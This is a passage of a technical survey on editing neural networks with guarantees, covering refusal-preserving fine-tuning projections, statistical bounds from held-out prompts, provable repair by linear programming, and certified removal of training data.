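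The timing of the projection also matters. Ponkshe et al. projected finished updates, which discards anything useful that training had placed in the removed directions. GuardSpace applies its projector throughout training, so the model can learn the task using the directions that remain. The GSM8K comparison suggests that both the timing and the choice of directions affect safety. Among methods based on alignment directions, intervening during training left 14.4% of answers harmful, compared with 36.0% for projecting afterwards. Switching to directions from harmful prompts lowered the rate to 3.6%. The methods also differ in other ways, so these drops only roughly indicate the size of each effect.

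The two findings can therefore both be true. Ponkshe's experiments count strongly against filtering harm out of a finished update with directions taken from alignment training, but they don't rule out preserving refusals while a model learns something else. A direct test would apply GuardSpace's projector to Ponkshe's finished updates and use Ponkshe's subspaces throughout training.

### What held-out prompts can establish

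A developer can also set the geometry aside and test the edited model on new prompts. Let p be the share of prompts on which the edit changes the behaviour in question. The chance that n independent prompts all show no change is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this, a test with no changes would occur less than 5% of the time. With 3,000 prompts and no changes, the 95% upper bound is therefore 0.1%. Reducing it to 0.01% takes 30,000 prompts.

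The bound rises to about 4.7/n if one answer changes and 6.3/n if two do. The same calculation for GuardSpace's two harmful answers out of 340 gives an upper bound of about 1.8% on the harmful rate. This doesn't bound the rate of change, because the two harmful answers before fine-tuning may have come from different prompts. Measuring change requires comparing the old and new answers to each prompt.

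This guarantee needs no assumption about linearity, curvature or network width, and it covers prompts outside the test set. It requires the test prompts to be independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts it is meant to cover. Hundreds of rewordings of one request therefore provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent prompts. The developer must also keep the test prompts out of the protected set and avoid using them to choose between versions of the edit. If the developer tries ten versions on the same prompts and keeps one that shows no changes, the bound rises from 3/n to about 5.3/n.

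A low average rate can also hide a complete failure on a rare kind of request. If questions about one dangerous subject make up 0.1% of the distribution, the edit could change the answer to every one of them, and a test of 3,000 prompts would still have about a 5% chance of including none. A developer who cares about that subject needs a separate sample of questions about it, with its own bound. Neither bound applies to attackers, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

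The bound applies to one fixed set of weights. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that input–output tests run before an update cannot guarantee how a model will behave after it. The developer therefore has to run the test on the edited model and repeat it after every later edit.

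## Edits that come with a proof: single-layer repair and certified data removal

Some edits come with a mathematical proof instead of a statistical bound from test prompts. Provable repair changes a network so that it is guaranteed to label every input on a list correctly. Certified data removal changes a trained model so that it is nearly indistinguishable from one trained without a particular example. The remainder of the linear approximation is exactly zero in the usual repair methods and has a proven bound in the original removal method.

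### A repair in the final layer

If an edit changes only a classifier's final layer, the features feeding into that layer stay fixed, so the scores are exactly linear in the weight change. An input keeps its label if the winning score stays above each of the others, which gives a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming finds the smallest weight change that satisfies all the inequalities, or proves that none exists.

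Suppose a network has two features, h₁ and h₂, and gives label A when the score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ is positive and label B when it is negative. The weights are (1, −1). An input with features (1, 2) scores −1 and gets label B, but it should get A. The editor wants to fix this while keeping the labels of three other inputs, and wants every score to be at least 1 away from zero. If the edit adds d₁ and d₂ to the weights, the requirements are

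- d₁ + 2d₂ ≥ 2, for the input to repair
- 2d₂ ≤ 1, for the protected input (0, 2)
- 2d₁ + d₂ ≥ 0, for the protected input (2, 1)
- d₁ + 6d₂ ≤ 4, for the protected input (1, 6).

The solution with the smallest |d₁| + |d₂| is d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.5. With no protected inputs, it would be d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1.

| Features | Correct label | Original score | Repair without protection | Repair with protection |
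|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), to repair | A | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2), protected | B | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| (2, 1), protected | A | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| (1, 6), protected | B | −5 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 3), not protected | B | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Projection would have allowed no repair here, because two of the protected inputs already span both weight directions. The linear program succeeds because it preserves only the labels, so the scores can change. The proof covers only the listed inputs, and the last row shows an unlisted input changing from B to A.

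### Earlier layers and whole regions

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends this method to earlier layers. In a ReLU network, changing a weight in an earlier layer can switch units on or off as well as change how much they pass forward, so the output is no longer linear in the weights. Finding a repair is then NP-hard, even within one layer.

The repair method uses two copies of the network. The activation copy never changes and determines which units are on. The value copy computes the output using those on/off settings, regardless of what its own units receive. If an edit changes one layer of the value copy, everything after that layer is a fixed linear function, so the output changes by exactly JΔ however large the edit is. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the value copy replaces the function with its tangent line at the point where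 the activation copy evaluates it. The drawback is that the repaired model is no longer an ordinary network, since it has to store the original network plus the edited layer and run both copies.

The same construction can cover infinitely many inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. Editing the value copy doesn't move the boundaries between regions. If a linear function meets a linear requirement at every corner of a flat-sided region, it meets the requirement everywhere inside, so the linear program only needs constraints at the corners.

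In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, the output has to stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. Within that range the network is linear on each side of 1, so checking 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough, and changing a single weight by 0.2 repairs it. In practice, they could find the linear regions quickly only along lines in the input space for large networks, or across planes for medium-sized ones.

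| Network | Weights | What the repair guarantees | Time | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, for photographs | 727,626 | Labels of 752 images | 8.5 minutes | 5.3 points of accuracy |
| Digit classifier | 88,010 | Labels along 100 lines from clean to foggy digits | 11 minutes | 2.4 points of accuracy |
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,350 | One safety rule on ten planes of inputs | 21 seconds | None of 5,466 sampled points |

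The SqueezeNet result is for the layer whose repair did the least damage, measured on about 500 images. For two of the ten layers, the program proved that no repair of this kind existed. Ordinary fine-tuning did more damage, lowering accuracy by 13 to 15 points. On the digits, however, the better of two fine-tuning settings did 3.2 points of damage and took 1.6 seconds. It raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 60 points, compared with 43 for the provable repair, but fine-tuning gave no guarantee for the points along the lines.

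### Keeping the ordinary architecture

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) avoids the second copy by adding inequalities that fix each unit as on or off for the specified inputs. As long as the new weights satisfy these inequalities, the output is linear in one layer's weights and the biases from that layer onwards. The extra inequalities can exclude repairs that would have worked, so the method can fail even when a repair exists.

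To cover a region, the method first adjusts the network until the whole region lies within one linear piece, then repairs the corners. Repairing the corners alone isn't enough, because the output can still break the limit between them. In one example, the output had to stay at or below 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. It met this limit at both ends but reached 0.532 at an input of 2.

Correcting ResNet152's errors on 50 photographs took 49 minutes and lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1.3 points. The network has 60 million weights. For VGG19, which has 144 million, correcting 50 errors took 61 minutes and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

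Their results on ACAS Xu show how much the choice of specification matters. They first repaired 24 small boxes of inputs that contained safety violations. This also fixed all 169,625 violations they tested outside the boxes, but it made 0.6% of 284 million previously safe points unsafe. They then divided the input space into 27,600 pieces and repaired all of them in 102 seconds, which proved that the network obeys all five safety rules everywhere. This was feasible because the network takes only five numbers as input and the rules apply to simple boxes of those numbers, whereas nobody has a comparable description of every dangerous request to a language model.

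The largest model in these studies is a vision transformer, ViT-L/32, with about 300 million weights. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur (2024) repaired its final layer so that the model correctly labelled 10,000 weather-damaged photographs from 20 classes. The repair took 52 minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.02 points. They made the program manageable by changing only the weights for classes in the repair set. On a smaller transformer, this restriction cut the time for 700 images from nearly eight hours to about four minutes.

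The low damage was measured in experiments and is not guaranteed. With 2,000 images, the same method caused damage of 0.01 points on ViT-L/32 but 11.3 points on ResNet152, and Nawas and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

They also leave language tasks to future work. A language model's final layer is also linear in its weights, provided it doesn't share them with the input layer. If the model always picks the likeliest next token, a linear program could preserve a whole answer by preserving each token choice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token answer would need about 10 million inequalities, and the guarantee would cover only that exact prompt.

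### Removing a training example

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines a guarantee for deleting someone's data from a trained model at their request. It compares two random procedures: training on all the data and then removing one example from the trained model, and training without that example from the start. Removal is ε-certified if, for any set of possible models, the probabilities that the two procedures produce a model in that set differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1.

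Their method applies to linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights. At the trained weights w, the gradient of the total loss is zero. Taking out one example leaves a gradient of −g on the remaining data, where g was that example's contribution. A Newton step then moves the weights to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the remaining loss:

new weights = w + H⁻¹g,

where H is the Hessian of the remaining loss. At the exact minimum, the gradient would be zero. Guo and colleagues prove that the leftover gradient satisfies

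‖leftover gradient‖ ≤ γ(n − 1)·‖H⁻¹g‖² ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

Here n is the number of training examples, λ is the penalty strength, C limits the loss gradient of any one example, and γ limits how fast the second derivative of the loss can change. The inputs must have length at most one.

This bound is a constant times the squared length of the step, like the remainder bound for projected edits, but here the constants are known. For logistic regression, C is 1 and γ is ¼. With 10,001 examples, the leftover gradient is at most 0.01 if λ is 0.1, and at most 1 if λ is 0.01. For least-squares regression, the second derivative is constant, so γ is zero and one step removes the example exactly.

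A small leftover gradient can still reveal the deleted data. Suppose a weight is nonzero only when a certain example was in the training set. An edit that shrinks this weight almost to zero still shows that the example was there. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the loss, large enough to mask any leftover gradient up to the proven bound. The developer has to add this term during the original training, so they must plan for removals in advance. The bound grows in proportion to the number of removals, so a given amount of noise can cover only a limited number.

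An editor who only wants to preserve outputs has no deleted data to hide, so they don't need the noise, but the bound and the ability to repeat the step are still useful. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows how quickly the error can shrink when the loss is sufficiently curved and its Hessian changes smoothly. If the bound on the error after the first Newton step is a tenth of the original distance to the target, it is a thousandth after the second and a ten-millionth after the third.

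Refreshing a projection doesn't correct earlier errors in this way, but an editor who still has the protected inputs can add a correction. In the two-weight network, one projected step left the weights at 1.5 and 0.5, which reduced the protected product from 1 to 0.75. The smallest weight change that restores the product to 1 in the first-order approximation gives weights of 1.55 and 0.65 and an actual product of 1.0075.

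### Why neural networks need a different proof

The penalty in Guo's model keeps the loss curved upwards in every direction. H is therefore invertible, and a small gradient means that the weights are close to the minimum. The loss also has only one minimum, so retraining would reach the same one. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) assumes convexity to ensure that the minimum is unique.

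A neural network's gradient can be zero at many different weight settings, so a small leftover gradient doesn't show that the edited model resembles a retrained one. Its Hessian can also have zero or negative eigenvalues, so the Newton step may not exist or may increase the loss. A linear classifier on top of a frozen network still meets Guo's conditions, provided the frozen network was never trained on the data to be removed.

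*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one extension, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to H that is large enough to make every eigenvalue positive. But Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that this extension's guarantee requires a smooth loss and knowledge of the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue at the best weights.

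Koloskova and colleagues avoid both requirements by replacing the Newton step with noisy fine-tuning, which the survey *SoK* (2026) describes as the typical approach for non-convex models. They first shrink the weight vector to a length of at most C₀. They then fine-tune on the remaining data for T steps, limiting each gradient to a length of C₁ and adding random noise to every weight. The removal is certified if the noise variance at each step is

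σ² = 9·log(1/δ)·(C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T),

where η is the learning rate and δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. The proof makes no assumption about the loss or the architecture.

The guarantee requires a large amount of noise. Over all T steps, the noise added to each weight has a total standard deviation of at least 3C₀√log(1/δ)/ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 10C₀, so each weight receives noise about ten times as large as C₀, the permitted length of the whole weight vector. A single step would need about the same total noise, and Koloskova and colleagues note that adding it all at once often makes a model perform poorly. If the noise is spread over many steps, fine-tuning can repair some of the damage.

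They use a tighter formula in their experiments and report better results than existing methods. They also prove a version with weight decay, in which the noise depends less on C₀ as training continues. But that theorem requires each step to shrink the weights by more than half, which leaves little of the original model after a few steps.

This certificate covers data removal, but it doesn't limit how much other answers change. A safety patch needs that limit, and it also needs a guarantee that the behaviour is gone. The certificate doesn't provide this either, because the model could have learned the same behaviour from the remaining examples.

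### A linear approximation checked afterwards

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs text classifiers built on the transformers BERT and DistilBERT by changing the layer just before the final one. An activation function separates this layer from the scores, so the linear inequalities are only approximate, and there is no proved bound on the remainder. The method solves for an update, recomputes the approximation at the new weights and repeats, then runs the real network on every listed input.

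For BERT, they repaired 105 misclassified sentences and protected 800 reviews. All the repaired sentences got the right label and all the protected reviews kept theirs, but on 14 of the protected reviews, approximation error left the winning score ahead by less than the inequalities required. The repair also caused the model to misclassify 7.3% of 2,000 other reviews that it had classified correctly just before. When they protected no inputs, accuracy on the other reviews fell almost to zero.

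Running the repaired network establishes its labels on a finite list, whatever method produced the weights. In this case, a proved bound was also within reach. BERT's activation function here is tanh, whose second derivative never exceeds 0.77 in size. If uᵢ is the change in the input to unit i, and cᵢ is the difference between the two classes' final-layer weights for that unit, the error in the predicted lead is at most

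0.385·Σ|cᵢ|uᵢ².

Subtracting this amount from the predicted lead in each inequality would guarantee the required margins before anyone ran the repaired network, and would keep the optimisation problem convex. The bound is this simple because only one activation function and one fixed linear layer follow the edit. For an edit deeper in a transformer, the bound would also have to account for the attention, normalisation and activation functions in every later layer.
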